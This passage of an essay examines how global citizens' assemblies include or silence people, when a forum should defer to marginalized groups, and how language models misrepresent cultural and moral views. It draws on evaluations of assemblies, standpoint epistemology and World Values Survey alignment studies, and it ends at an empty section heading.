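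The evaluators only conjecture that the experts influenced the assembly, but the influence is easier to trace for one recommendation. On 21 October, the director of the Stop Ecocide Foundation testified about criminalizing ecocide, the mass destruction of ecosystems. Members began drafting their declaration that day, and criminalizing ecocide became one of its core recommendations. They may simply have found her case convincing, but the evaluators list no witness on the other side. They also say the groups defended the idea by appealing to principles such as fairness, without looking closely at whether it would work.

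Most experts spoke in recorded videos, so members had little chance to question them. Many members described the assembly as a classroom. Some treated the facilitators as teachers, and one facilitator complained that people often just repeated the briefing in other words.

Politeness also kept some topics out of the discussion. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to talk about a Chinese-owned coal plant on the island where they lived, but held back to avoid offending a Chinese member of the group. This came to light because an interviewer later asked the Southeast Asian member about the assembly in private and in their own language.

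All this gives some support to the weaker version of premise (3), that a forum can't *reliably* detect what it is losing. The evaluators saw no major disagreement within the expert committee about the briefing booklet, and it took people outside the committee to point out how little the booklet contained about adaptation.

### The second assembly

The Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*, a summary by the organizers, reports that 105 people from 60 countries and territories met for 42 hours between January and March 2026 to discuss food and climate change. Nearly everything published about the assembly comes from its organizers or their allies, and no independent evaluation seems to have appeared by October 2026.

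Some of its features match what Curato and colleagues had recommended. Rich Wilson, who also helped organize the 2021 assembly, writes in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) that the lottery slightly favoured the global South and places more vulnerable to climate change. According to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, members started from their own experience as well as expert material, and later weighed who would gain and lose from each approach. Regional partners worked alongside the hosts. The assembly also had support from Brazil, which held the presidency of the COP30 climate conference, whereas the 2021 assembly had no formal channel to the negotiators. These features look like lessons from 2021, though the organizers may have had other reasons for them.

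The evaluators had also wanted a more democratic way of setting the agenda. But Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026), published the day after the assembly opened, already gives the question members had to answer. These members also had 26 fewer hours than those in 2021, who had run short of time to work out the consequences of their proposals.

Wilson says each of the 22 recommendations won at least 85% support. He also says that support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points, including among people from livestock-farming communities, and that "nobody engineered that". Either good evidence or a one-sided briefing could produce such a shift. An evaluator could test for this by comparing groups that had received different briefings. With 85% support, as many as 15 people might still have opposed a recommendation,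 and it would matter a good deal if most of them were the farmers it affected.

Local assemblies seem to have had little chance to influence the 105 members. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* describes community assemblies as a way to involve many more people and encourage local action, and the assembly chosen by lottery as a source of a particular kind of legitimacy. Afterwards, the organizers published reports such as *Food + Climate + Farming*, which combines the 22 recommendations with insights from local assemblies and an analysis of over 7,000 other participatory processes. One member also took the discussion home to her village in Uganda. These exchanges may be useful, but they came after the members had reached their conclusions. To work like Fraser's counterpublics, local assemblies would have to meet first and be able to add to the agenda.

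### People who exclude themselves

For its Conference on the Future of Europe, the European Union chose 800 people at random and divided them into four panels of 200. A researcher observed six panel sessions and formally interviewed ten participants. Women, young people and those with less education spoke much less than educated men, particularly at first. In one hour-long discussion in Strasbourg, 25 of the 30 people who took part were men.

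The researcher was interested in "self-exclusion", in which a person wants to contribute but stays silent even though nobody is stopping her. In *deferential* self-exclusion, she feels she isn't entitled to speak, whatever she knows about the subject. A young French participant who was intimidated by the European Parliament building said it was "not my place at all". In *epistemic* self-exclusion, she thinks she doesn't know enough to say anything useful. According to one retired man, a facilitator asked his group why they weren't contributing, and somebody answered, "I don't know anything about it, so what should I say?"

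Active facilitation seemed to help more with the first kind. A facilitator who starts with easy topics and invites everyone to speak can convince a nervous person that she belongs there. Women and young people did speak more as the sessions went on. But inviting people to speak doesn't teach them how the EU makes laws. Participants couldn't choose their panel's topic, and their briefing document, about a dozen pages long, left out basic facts about how the EU works. One young woman had a kind facilitator who kept asking for her opinion, but she panicked and didn't say what she wanted to.

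The researcher suggests short, optional videos for people who know less about the topic. The videos would have to be short because the people who need them most, such as carers and manual workers, often have the least spare time.

This study is better at describing the two kinds of silence than at showing how common they are or how to remedy them. Half the interviewees were French, and all the interviews were in French or English, so people who spoke neither language couldn't explain their silence. Self-exclusion and boredom differ in whether the quiet person wants to talk, which an observer can't see. The two kinds also overlap. A former mine worker said both that he "wasn't good enough to speak" and that he didn't have enough information.

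The study also had no comparison group without active facilitation. Participants may have spoken more in later sessions because they had learned more about the subject, in which case some of the improvement came from reduced epistemic self-exclusion. The researcher had predicted that untrained participants would feel unqualified and stay silent, so there was a risk that she or he would find what was expected. The weak effect of facilitation on epistemic self-exclusion was a surprise, which makes that finding a little more credible.

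More teaching has its own risks. Members of the 2021 Global Assembly had weeks of instruction that the European panels lacked, and some ended up reciting it. This is another reason to ask members about their own experience before the first briefing, since someone who has already described the drought in her village can compare what she is taught with what she has seen.

### What gets harder with size

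Translation gets harder as an assembly adds languages. An assembly could avoid relying on English by translating directly between every pair of languages, but thirteen languages make 78 pairs. Members who share a language could instead discuss a question among themselves first, as Curato and colleagues also suggest. These members would then need a translator only to report their conclusions and hear everyone else's.

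Differences in schooling are also wider in a global assembly. The European panels had to make discussion work for both graduates and people with only primary education. The Global Assembly also included people who had never been to school, and asked them to use online whiteboards and read scientific summaries. The difficulty of attending varies more too, since few people in Europe have to borrow a generator to join a meeting.

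How remote a topic seems to members depends partly on how organizers word the question. A question for all of humanity has to be fairly general, and general questions favour people who are used to abstract discussion. For a member whose village had flooded, climate change became remote only when the materials described it in terms of emissions targets. Organizers could start by asking what people had lost in the flood and who should have helped them, then work towards the general question.

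Other problems also occur in smaller forums. Experts can narrow the discussion in a town hall, and men talk more than women in many national forums. Curato and colleagues cite a researcher who joined a citizens' assembly as a participant and found that people were nice to one another and rarely disagreed. Splitting a global forum into national ones would make translation easier, but it wouldn't solve these problems. It would also prevent some useful encounters. The islander never mentioned the coal plant, but in a forum limited to their own country, nobody from China would have been present to hear about it.

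### From policy to moral questions

These assemblies discussed policy, though the 2021 organizers also wanted moral guidance. One member of the expert committee said that citizens "can't go into detailed policy recommendations, but they can provide moral guidance". The resulting declaration was broad. Almost everyone favours fairness, so a statement supporting it shows little about what members would have given up for it. Organizers of a moral forum would learn more by asking members to choose between two fair-sounding proposals that place the burdens on different people.

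Epistemic self-exclusion might be less common in a moral discussion. Someone who has no opinion about the EU's legislative process may be sure that her employer treats her badly. But she might say nothing if asked how much weight to give people who won't exist for a million years, especially if philosophers had written the briefing.

Translation would probably cause more trouble. If a translator leaves out an anecdote about a power station, the listener may still get the point about coal, but when someone is explaining why an act was humiliating, the anecdote may be most of her evidence. Words such as "dignity" and "duty" may also have no close equivalent in another language, so people could agree on a sentence and mean different things by it.

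A long reflection lasting centuries would at least have more time than the 2021 assembly, whose members drafted their declaration within about three weeks of their first session because COP26 was about to start. But a farmer who took part would still lose a day's work.

More time wouldn't necessarily make people more candid. The islander was reluctant to criticize a power plant in front of someone who merely came from the same country as its owners. It would presumably be harder to tell another member that his religion wrongs women, or that his family's wealth came from a crime. A global moral forum would need a way for members to raise such things privately, and someone to put them to the group without naming who raised them.

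## Deciding when to defer and to whom

When a facilitator passes on a remark without naming its author, the other participants can judge it only by its content. If they know the speaker belongs to the group they are discussing, they also have to decide how much that matters. They could defer to her, which means adopting her judgment because of who she is, without assessing her reasons.

### Who gets into the room

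The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò made the best-known argument against deference in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), an essay he later developed into the book *Elite Capture* (2022). The essay describes a phone call in which Helen, a freelance journalist, offered him a story she had been planning, because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor on the way to tenure and hadn't grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. He thinks that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

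Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint epistemology. He agrees with the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, who argued in the Sooty Empiric blog post *Empiricism is a Standpoint Epistemology* (2018) that anyone who thinks people learn from experience should accept them. But Táíwò worries about the habit of applying these claims by deferring to whichever person present best fits the relevant social category.

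Táíwò makes two claims, one about selection and one about responsibility, and they call for different remedies. The first is that people who speak for a marginalized group in influential places mostly got there because they are unlike the rest of the group. Since 1965, American immigration law has favoured skilled workers. This helped Táíwò's parents enter the country, and their advantages helped him get into the advanced classes that led to university. He compares about 112,000 Nigerian Americans with advanced degrees to the 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day. When others defer to people like him as spokespeople for the group's less advantaged members, the likely result is "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources.

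The responsibility claim is that deference excuses everyone else from work they ought to share. If Helen gives up her story, she no longer has to find out what is happening in the neighbourhood, and nobody can blame her for getting it wrong. Táíwò thinks this habit encourages moral cowardice. He also thinks it is unfair to the people deferred to, because others expect their suffering to have taught them something. In his view, suffering damages people more often than it educates them. The introduction to Jacobin's interview *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022) adds that deference weakens relationships between people working towards the same end.

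A forum could solve one of these problems and still have the other. Choosing members by lottery would reduce the selection problem, though volunteering and dropping out would bring some of it back. But those members could still vote as the domestic worker tells them without thinking about what she said. A forum's members could also think hard about everything they hear but hear only from professors.

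The selection claim has better support, but Táíwò's figures show only that the people in the room are richer and better educated than the people they represent, not how far the two groups' moral views differ. A privileged member of a group may also know more than anyone else present, as Senator Moseley-Braun apparently did about the Confederate flag. Táíwò grants this, and says that deference often improves on what came before. He objects that it doesn't change who is in the room. The responsibility claim is a prediction about what the habit of deferring does to people, and he supports it with reflection on his own experience, not data.

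### Including people without deferring to them

Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, agree with much of this but deny that standpoint theory ever required deference. They distinguish practical deference from "pure" deference, a term from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. Deference to climate scientists is practical when a person could in principle check what they say but doesn't have the time. Deference is pure when the listener could never reach the truth herself. Standpoint theory would require pure deference only if privileged people could never learn what marginalized people know, and Tilton and Toole think they can learn it.

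Some philosophers defend deference. Pearlman and Williams, whom Tilton and Toole discuss, imagine a non-binary person telling someone that marking all-gender bathrooms with mermaids or aliens is harmful, even if the signs are well meant. Pearlman and Williams think the listener should normally accept this even if the speaker gives no reasons, because the speaker has more expertise about such experiences.

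Tilton and Toole reply that the listener would then have a correct belief that he couldn't explain or defend to others. He probably wouldn't recognize a similar harm elsewhere. For example, he might take down the mermaid and then joke about pronouns in the staff newsletter. If everyone habitually deferred in this way, privileged people would never learn to notice such harms, and marginalized people would have to get everything right for them.

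Tilton and Toole recommend giving "special weight" to what marginalized people say on topics where their marginalization is relevant. They say a listener who is surprised by a claim, progressive or not, should try to find out why the speaker believes it. They accept that marginalized people can be wrong about their own oppression, but warn against dismissing them too quickly.

It isn't clear what should happen when the listener has asked for the reasons, thought about them and still doesn't see the problem. Either the speaker's word stops counting, in which case "special weight" only meant listening for longer, or it still counts and the listener is deferring to her a little. Deferring a little seems more sensible, since people can't always explain what they know, and members of a forum with hundreds of questions can't all be expected to understand every answer. So Tilton and Toole's view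 leaves room for practical deference, but it would go to whoever has done the work of understanding a problem, whether or not she suffers from it.

### Where to look and what to conclude

*Zetetic standpoint epistemology* makes a narrower proposal. It divides an inquiry into choosing a question, gathering evidence and closing the question, and gives social position a role only in gathering evidence. Oppressed people tend to know more about oppression, partly because they learn from one another. An inquirer who knows nothing else about her possible informants should therefore ask oppressed people first, though she doesn't have to believe what they tell her.

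Someone deciding whom to defer to should give people's histories, once she knows them, more weight than their social position. Between two members of the same racial minority, she should usually first ask the one who has lived with discrimination, not the one who grew up rich enough to avoid it. By this rule, Helen should have looked for people who lived in the neighbourhood she was writing about.

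In replies to a reader, the post's authors add two refinements. First, someone who escaped disadvantage by working out how to resist it is well worth asking, unlike someone whose parents' money shielded them from it. Second, some wrongs consist in treating one group as inferior to another, which may not be visible from either side alone. A cleaner who gets no sick pay may not know that the office staff do, so the inquirer has to compare what both sides report.

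This answers the selection claim well, but it doesn't show how a forum should settle a question when well-placed witnesses contradict one another. It also leaves open whether there are moral reasons for something closer to full deference.

### What the group would vote for

Bright (2024), in *Duboisian Leadership through Standpoint Epistemology*, does offer a way to settle the question. He defends deferring to the majority of a marginalized group rather than to whichever members happen to be present. On his account, a group's standpoint on a question is roughly the answer that would win a majority vote of its members. He takes the idea from W. E. B. Du Bois, the American sociologist and campaigner for Black civil rights. A leader's job, on this view, is to voice the group's view even when she thinks it is mistaken. To learn what the group thinks, she has to find out what people say and do.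 Otherwise she is practising "car window sociology", like someone who forms opinions about a neighbourhood while driving through it.

Bright's reason for trusting the majority comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem applies to majority votes between two options by people who are competent and independent in a simple sense. If each voter has a 55% chance of being right, the majority among 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and the majority among 1,001 is right about 99.9% of the time. But if each voter has only a 45% chance, the majority among 1,001 is almost always wrong.

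Whether a group's members are more like the 55% voters or the 45% ones depends on the question. They probably do better than chance at judging whether their employers respect them. But if others have taught them to expect little, they might do worse than chance at judging whether they deserve respect. Their judgments also wouldn't be independent, because they all learned the same lesson.

Bright drops the achievement thesis, the claim that a group has to work out a standpoint through struggle. He fears that educated people will decide in advance which opinions count as an achievement, and then ignore members of the group who hold others. Kai Milanovich (2025) defends the thesis, arguing that misinformation, advertising and nationalist rhetoric influence marginalized people as they do everyone else, so a majority of them may hold false beliefs about themselves or about another marginalized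 group. Milanovich cites a case from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, in which a woman in rural India comes to believe, after talking to her community, that her partner's violence against her is normal. Bright's leader would have to report that view if most of the women held it.

Milanovich also thinks a standpoint should explain how people came to believe what they do, which a count of opinions can't do. Working out this explanation can reveal allies. Disabled people and trans people both have to plan their days around the few bathrooms they can safely use, but polling each group separately might never show that they share this problem.

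Milanovich replies to Bright's worry about elites that a group never finishes revising its standpoint, and that an analysis that doesn't fit the members' experience has failed by its own standards. This is reasonable, but it leaves open who decides that the analysis has failed. If the leaders decide, Bright's worry still applies, and if the members decide, the leaders need something like Bright's vote to find out what the members think.

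### One question, three answers

Suppose a forum asks whether it is wrong to employ a live-in servant. A city's 100 current and former live-in domestic workers give three different answers.

- **The spokespeople.** Five leaders of the workers' association, none of whom has lived in for years, say it is always wrong and society should phase it out.
- **The majority.** Seventy workers say it is fine at a decent wage, since it saves them rent.
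- **A minority.** Twenty-five migrants say it is wrong when a worker can't quit without leaving the country. Their own visas are valid only while they stay with their present employer.

| Rule | What the forum would do |
|---|---|
| Defer to whoever speaks for the group | Call for an end to live-in service |
| Follow the majority (Bright) | Accept live-in service at a decent wage |
| Follow only a three-quarters majority | Follow nobody, since no answer has 75 supporters |
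| Let social position guide the search (the zetetic proposal) | Question current workers, with and without tied visas, before concluding anything |
| Give special weight (Tilton and Toole) | Ask all three for their reasons, then reach its own verdict |
| Look for an achieved standpoint (Milanovich) | Give the workers time to compare experiences and criticize one another's answers, including the leaders' |

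The row for a three-quarters majority is a version of Bright's rule, since Milanovich notes that Bright is open to other ways of counting. Someone also has to decide who votes. If the forum counts only the workers whose visas tie them to an employer, the minority becomes the whole electorate and the result changes. To justify where he draws the boundary, Bright needs a reason that doesn't already assume which answer is right.

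A forum that investigated might find that the majority and the minority don't disagree. The seventy in the majority were describing jobs they could leave, and if asked about jobs they couldn't leave, they might agree with the migrants. The forum could then conclude that live-in service is acceptable only if the worker is free to leave, a conclusion it couldn't have reached by counting the original answers.

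The leaders could also be right, even though there are few of them. Perhaps they have handled hundreds of complaints and know that anyone who sleeps in her employer's house ends up working at night. The forum should ask to see the complaints. The investigation might still end in disagreement. If the seventy learned about the visas and replied that the migrants should be grateful for the money, the forum would have to judge between the two groups, and a majority vote would favor the people who don't bear the harm.

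### Four ways to give weight

A forum can put these ideas into practice through full deference, extra weight, a duty to investigate or a veto.

*Epistemic Solidarity and Deference* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2024) quotes an advocate for autistic people in support of deference, who said that anyone acting for a group must "defer to the leadership of the people who are directly affected". The advocate then explained this as not making policy without consulting them. That is a much weaker requirement, because a forum can consult everyone without following anyone's advice. Deferring to "leadership" also risks the problem that Táíwò describes.

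The best reason for full deference is that it spares people from justifying themselves repeatedly. Berenstain has written about the burden on marginalized people when privileged people expect to be taught by them, and a listener who follows Tilton and Toole's advice to keep asking why could easily add to that burden. Deference suits narrow claims, such as whether a remark hurt or whether a ramp is too steep. It fails when members of a marginalized group disagree, and it is a poor basis for deciding what other people owe its members.

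Extra weight can mean treating a speaker as more reliable. Suppose a member of the forum thinks there is a 30% chance that a practice humiliates the people it affects, and a witness then says that it does. The member should become 39% confident if the witness gets such questions right 60% of the time, and 63% confident if the witness gets them right 80% of the time. If five witnesses who are right 80% of the time reached this view independently, the member could be over 99% confident. But if all five were repeating what one organizer told them, the member should stay at 63%. Giving weight to each speaker's identity without asking where the view came from could therefore magnify the influence of a few leaders. The reliability figures are guesses, though for factual claims a forum could check how earlier testimony turned out.

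Giving some people's views extra weight can also mean giving them extra votes. Supporters of "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable, usually mean knowledge from books and universities. *Standpoints, Knowledge, and Power* (2024) introduces a "standpoint epistocracy", which would instead give power mainly to the least privileged, because of what they know about disadvantage. This would correct for rich people's influence outside the vote. But the extra votes would go to those who turn up, who are seldom the worst off. The votes would also count on every question, including those where experiencing disadvantage gives people no relevant knowledge.

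Under a duty to investigate, the forum can't close a question until it has looked into what the affected people said and published its findings. This duty fits the zetetic proposal and Tilton and Toole's idea of special weight, but another argument for it doesn't depend on anyone's superior knowledge. *Zetetic rights and wrong(ing)s* (2025) defends rights that people have simply because they take part in a group inquiry, including a right to help and a right to influence its course. If the forum dropped a member's point without looking into it, she could complain that it had wronged her, even if her point was mistaken.

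An investigation is worth little if the people under suspicion carry it out. In 2014, the city of Flint, Michigan, began drawing its water from the Flint River, and within a month residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and had an alarming smell. As Táíwò tells it, the state's environmental agency had fifty trained scientists and insisted that the water was safe. It later produced a report that showed lead within the legal limit only because it left out two contaminated samples. Residents recruited their own scientists, gave their neighbours sampling kits and showed that the report was fraudulent. The state later agreed to a $600 million settlement.

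This is Táíwò's model of what to do instead of deferring. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch was Black, like many of the residents, so deferring to him because of his race would not have helped them. They needed a laboratory to test the water, not someone who understood how it felt to drink it. A forum could let the affected group choose at least half of the investigators, or all of them, and set a deadline so that nobody can use the inquiry to delay a decision. It could also suspend the practice in the meantime if that would do little harm. On a moral question, the investigators could at least settle the factual part, such as whether workers can quit.

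The case for giving a group a veto is that its members have to live with the decision. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren traces the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a part in it to the Roman law maxim "what touches all must be approved by all". A right to take part is weaker than a right to approve, and only a right to approve amounts to a veto. If a decision affects everyone, this argument gives no single group special power, so a veto makes most sense for decisions that mainly affect the group that holds it.

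A veto fails when the wrong people within the group hold it. In the example, the five leaders could block a rule that seventy workers want. If the workers voted on the veto instead, the seventy could block a visa reform that only the migrants need. A forum could reduce both risks by requiring a secret ballot of the members and barring a group from vetoing protections for its own minorities.

### Signs that a few people have captured a group's voice

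A forum that relies on spokespeople can start by counting how many different people speak. Suppose it holds twelve hearings on domestic work with three places for workers at each, and four people fill 30 of the 36 places. They may be the only workers who speak the forum's language or can get a day off. The forum could pay for interpreters and lost wages and see whether new people come. If the same four still fill most of the places, it should ask who chooses the speakers.

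Organizers should also compare the group's positions with its funders' interests. The association that wants to end live-in service might get most of its money from an agency that sends out cleaners by the day. Funders often look for groups that already agree with them, so this wouldn't prove that the agency had bought the association's opinion. The evidence would be stronger if the association changed its position soon after the money arrived, or kept quiet about the wages the agency pays.

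The most direct check is to survey ordinary members privately, without going through the leaders. If the leaders say that most workers want to end live-in service, but only 30 of 100 randomly sampled members of a large association do, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, because the margin of error is about nine points either way.

A gap like that doesn't prove capture. Milanovich quotes the philosopher Alison Jaggar, who held that surveying women's beliefs can't reveal a feminist standpoint while men dominate women. The leaders could say the same about surveying their members. The forum can test this by having the leaders present their reasons to a random group of members and having someone who disagrees present the other side. The members should then have time to talk among themselves before answering the survey again in private. If many of them now agree with the leaders, the leaders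 may well have understood something the others hadn't yet had a chance to work out. If not, the forum should stop treating the leaders' view as the group's, though the leaders' reasons could still be good.

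## Checking what language models leave out

Surveying a group's ordinary members is expensive and takes months. With a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, people can estimate in seconds what Nigerian nurses or Polish pensioners think. A forum that relies on a model needs to know whose moral concepts it favours and which ones it leaves out.

### Where the skew comes from

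A language model learns first from text, and most of that text comes from fewer than twenty languages. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compare how strong 7,613 languages are among their speakers with how much of each exists online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but barely appears on the platforms that supply training text, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large presence. Khanna and Li class 27% of languages as "Invisible Giants", an exaggerated name for any language with above-median strength and below-median online presence. Most languages are so small that one can be above the median with far fewer than a million speakers. Still, a concept that people use in conversation and seldom write down may reach a model only through an outsider's description in English.

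After this first stage, developers usually pay people to compare the model's answers, then adjust the model to give more of the kinds of answers those people prefer. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, argue that the raters' cultural backgrounds influence the model through this process. They cite research by David Rozado, who found that chatbots lean left on political tests while the same kinds of model without the later training are fairly neutral. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result from OpinionQA, a 2023 test built on American polls, in which models tuned on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-paid, well-educated Americans. Neither result shows that the raters' own opinions were responsible, because developers also write the instructions that raters follow.

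Models also tend towards the most common answer. Suppose 60% of the relevant text treats caring for one's parents as a choice and 40% treats it as a binding duty. A model that always gives its most likely answer will call it a choice every time. Developers can make a model vary its answers, but the variation may not match what people think. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that people within each country differed widely. But models gave mostly secular answers that favoured self-expression in every language tested except Hindi, in which some models switched to more traditional answers.

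It is hard to tell how much each cause contributes. If the language of the training text mattered most, models from different countries should lean towards their own populations. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested small models from the United States, Poland and China, and none favoured its home country. The Chinese model's worst results were for Chinese people. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), a model with extra training for Arabic did not move towards Arab values either. But small models may be bad at answering surveys, so these results don't rule out an effect of language in larger ones.

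### Four injustices and an erasure

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) extends Fricker's two kinds of epistemic injustice to systems that produce text and images, and divides each kind in two.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats prejudiced claims from its training text | In a test with 100 requests for false stories, ChatGPT complied with 80. One story called the grieving parents of a school shooting's victims paid actors. |
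| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People use a model to fabricate material that discredits a group | Users of the website 4chan shared a guide to making racist images with Microsoft's image generator. |
| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model misrepresents experiences because it lacks the concepts to interpret them | An image generator gave Native Americans and feudal Japanese warriors broad, modern American smiles. |
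| Hermeneutical access injustice | A model gives people worse or different information because of who they are | GPT-3.5 gave lower death tolls for an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants in Turkish than in Kurdish. |

The test with false stories is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the testers asked for falsehoods. The airstrike case is more worrying for a forum, because a Turkish member and a Kurdish member could ask the same model for the facts, get different numbers, and each think the other was lying.

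In 2025 the philosopher Mollema introduced the term "generative hermeneutical erasure". *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as the "erasure of certain ways of knowing by generative AI". *Co-Construction Blindness and Asymmetric Epistemic Vulnerability in Human-LLM Interaction* (Ximenes, 2026) interprets it to mean that users end up without the vocabulary to name what the system has failed to represent about them. Erasure in this sense goes further than Kay and colleagues' hermeneutical ignorance, in which the model misunderstands a group that may still understand itself well. To test whether such erasure happens, researchers would have to follow a community's vocabulary for years as its members started using models.

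### Measuring the distance

Researchers can measure the skew in a model's opinions more quickly. Since 1981, the World Values Survey has collected answers to standard questions about religion, family, work and government from people in more than 90 countries. Researchers give a model the same questions and compare its answers with each country's.

Suppose a model answers yes to a question 70% of the time, while 60% of people in country A and 20% of people in country B answer yes. The model's distance from A is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and its distance from B is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Researchers average such distances over many questions. If the answers run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", they usually use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale answers would have to move to match. On a four-point scale, moving everyone by one step gives a distance of a third, and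 moving everyone from one end to the other gives a distance of 1.

A model can be a short distance from a country's answers and still leave out a significant group. If a researcher tells the model to answer as someone from country B and it then gives the answer no every time, its distance from B falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but it no longer represents the fifth of the population who say yes. If these are mostly the country's poorest people, the model looks more accurate while omitting the views that a forum is most likely to miss.

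The best-known early studies used this approach or something close to it. "Which Humans?" (2023), by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, compared a model's answers with people's on psychological measures and found that the model most resembled people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. GlobalOpinionQA (2023), by Esin Durmus and colleagues, combined the World Values Survey with international polls by the Pew Research Center. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT models ten questions from the World Values Survey and found that their answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, the match improved for 71% to 81% of countries when the later GPT models were told which nationality to answer as. All of these models are now several generations old.

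### What newer models do

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, put ten survey questions to four models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They placed the models' answers and those of 40 countries on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to self-expression. The models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest position when the prompt named no country, and 0.15 to 0.24 units away when it named the country.

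That is a big improvement, though the first figures make the models look more biased than they are. Countries are on average 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so even a model that described the average human perfectly would miss a country's values by about that much on average. Only the remaining 0.09 to 0.22 units can count as bias towards some countries' values.

Daryani and colleagues also report that the models' picture of a country is 4.5 to 7 years out of date on average. This probably overstates the delay, because they matched each answer to the nearest past survey. A model could therefore never appear ahead of the latest survey, and random errors would also look like delays. Their results on changes of direction are harder to explain away. Six countries had sharply reversed course at some point, and the four models reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 cases. A model may still give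 the old opinions of a group whose members have recently changed their minds, perhaps because they organized.

Writing to a model in another language seems to do very little to bring its answers closer to those of people who speak that language. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions in seven languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing only the language moved one model's answers 0.012 closer to those of the language's speakers and moved the other three models' answers between 0.005 and 0.034 further away. Asking the models to predict how someone from a given country would answer worked better for three of the four, but it narrowed a gap of roughly 0.37 by at most 0.075.

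Part of the remaining gap comes from the way answers were collected, not from bias. Wedgwood and colleagues collected one answer per question under each condition, and a single answer can't reflect how a country is divided. If 60% of people say yes, a model that says yes still leaves a gap of 0.4.

Most people ask models for help rather than giving them surveys. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, while posing as users from ten countries. Two other models rated how individualist the advice was on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries would predict. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was less individualist than predicted, because the models treated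 Japanese people as more group-minded than they say they are. When the user's country was already stated, writing in the local language made Claude's advice less individualist and Gemini's more individualist, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's.

The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the two AI judges agreed only moderately and the survey doesn't cover the dilemmas themselves. For example, Jeripity Venkata compared the advice about arranged marriage with how acceptable people find divorce, but a Nigerian woman who disapproves of divorce might still want her niece to be able to refuse a husband.

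The exception was a dilemma in which the user wondered whether to challenge a manager, where the models were slightly more deferential than the survey would predict. A score for individualism therefore doesn't show whether a model favours the weaker party. A domestic worker who asks whether she can refuse an extra evening might get advice that suits her employer, even from a model that generally favours personal freedom.

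Developers can also retrain a model to correct its skew, but the correction may shift the problem to another group. Czolgowski and Iyasele gave the Polish model extra training on the five groups it had represented worst. Its bias fell by 16.8%, and its results improved for all five groups. But elderly Chinese people replaced elderly Americans as the group it represented worst.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* found the familiar Western lean in ten models but attributes it mainly to the method, which reduces ten questions in English to two dimensions. If this is right, better surveys should remove some of the lean, but probably not all of it, because Jeripity Venkata's models leaned towards individualism even without a questionnaire.

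### Speaking for a group and writing for its members

The computer scientists Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argued in 2025 that models that stand in for human participants tend to misportray and flatten the groups they imitate. They compared four models' answers with those of 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. A model misportrays a group when its answers resemble what outsiders think the group would say. This can happen because text that mentions an identity often comes from people who don't share it. A model flattens a group when its answers vary less than the members' own do. Wedgwood and colleagues cite this work as a reason not to treat a closer match with survey averages as faithful representation.

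In the earlier example about live-in servants, the majority, the migrants with tied visas, and the association's leaders gave three different answers. A model asked to speak as a domestic worker might give the majority's view a hundred times, so the forum would never hear about the visas. It might just as easily give the leaders' view, since they are the most likely to have published theirs. Asking the model more times wouldn't help in either case.

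Models can also change what people write themselves. In an experiment published in 2025 by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, 118 people from India and the United States wrote about culturally specific topics, with and without AI suggestions for how to continue. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians and pulled the Indians' writing towards Western styles. This was a small study of style, so it doesn't show that anyone's moral views changed. But forum organizers who want to know how people describe a wrong should ask for the drafts people wrote before accepting any suggestions.

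### What a survey cannot detect

A more basic limit of all the survey measures is that somebody chose the questions and possible answers in advance. If a language model had existed in 1974, trained on the newspapers, novels and court opinions of the time, its answers to a survey about work could have matched those of American women perfectly. The survey might have asked how satisfied they were, whether they trusted their employers and why they last left a job, with "personal reasons" among the options for the last question.

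The distance between a model's answers and a survey's could be zero even if neither contained the concept of sexual harassment. Carmita Wood complained that the state had put her under the wrong heading, and a model that reproduced that heading would count as accurate. Adding more countries or languages to the survey wouldn't expose the problem if every version used the same headings.

The same could happen with questions about care. A model might predict exactly how many people in each country think families should look after their elderly, and its answers might still leave out who will do the work and whether she can refuse.

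### Testing for missing concepts

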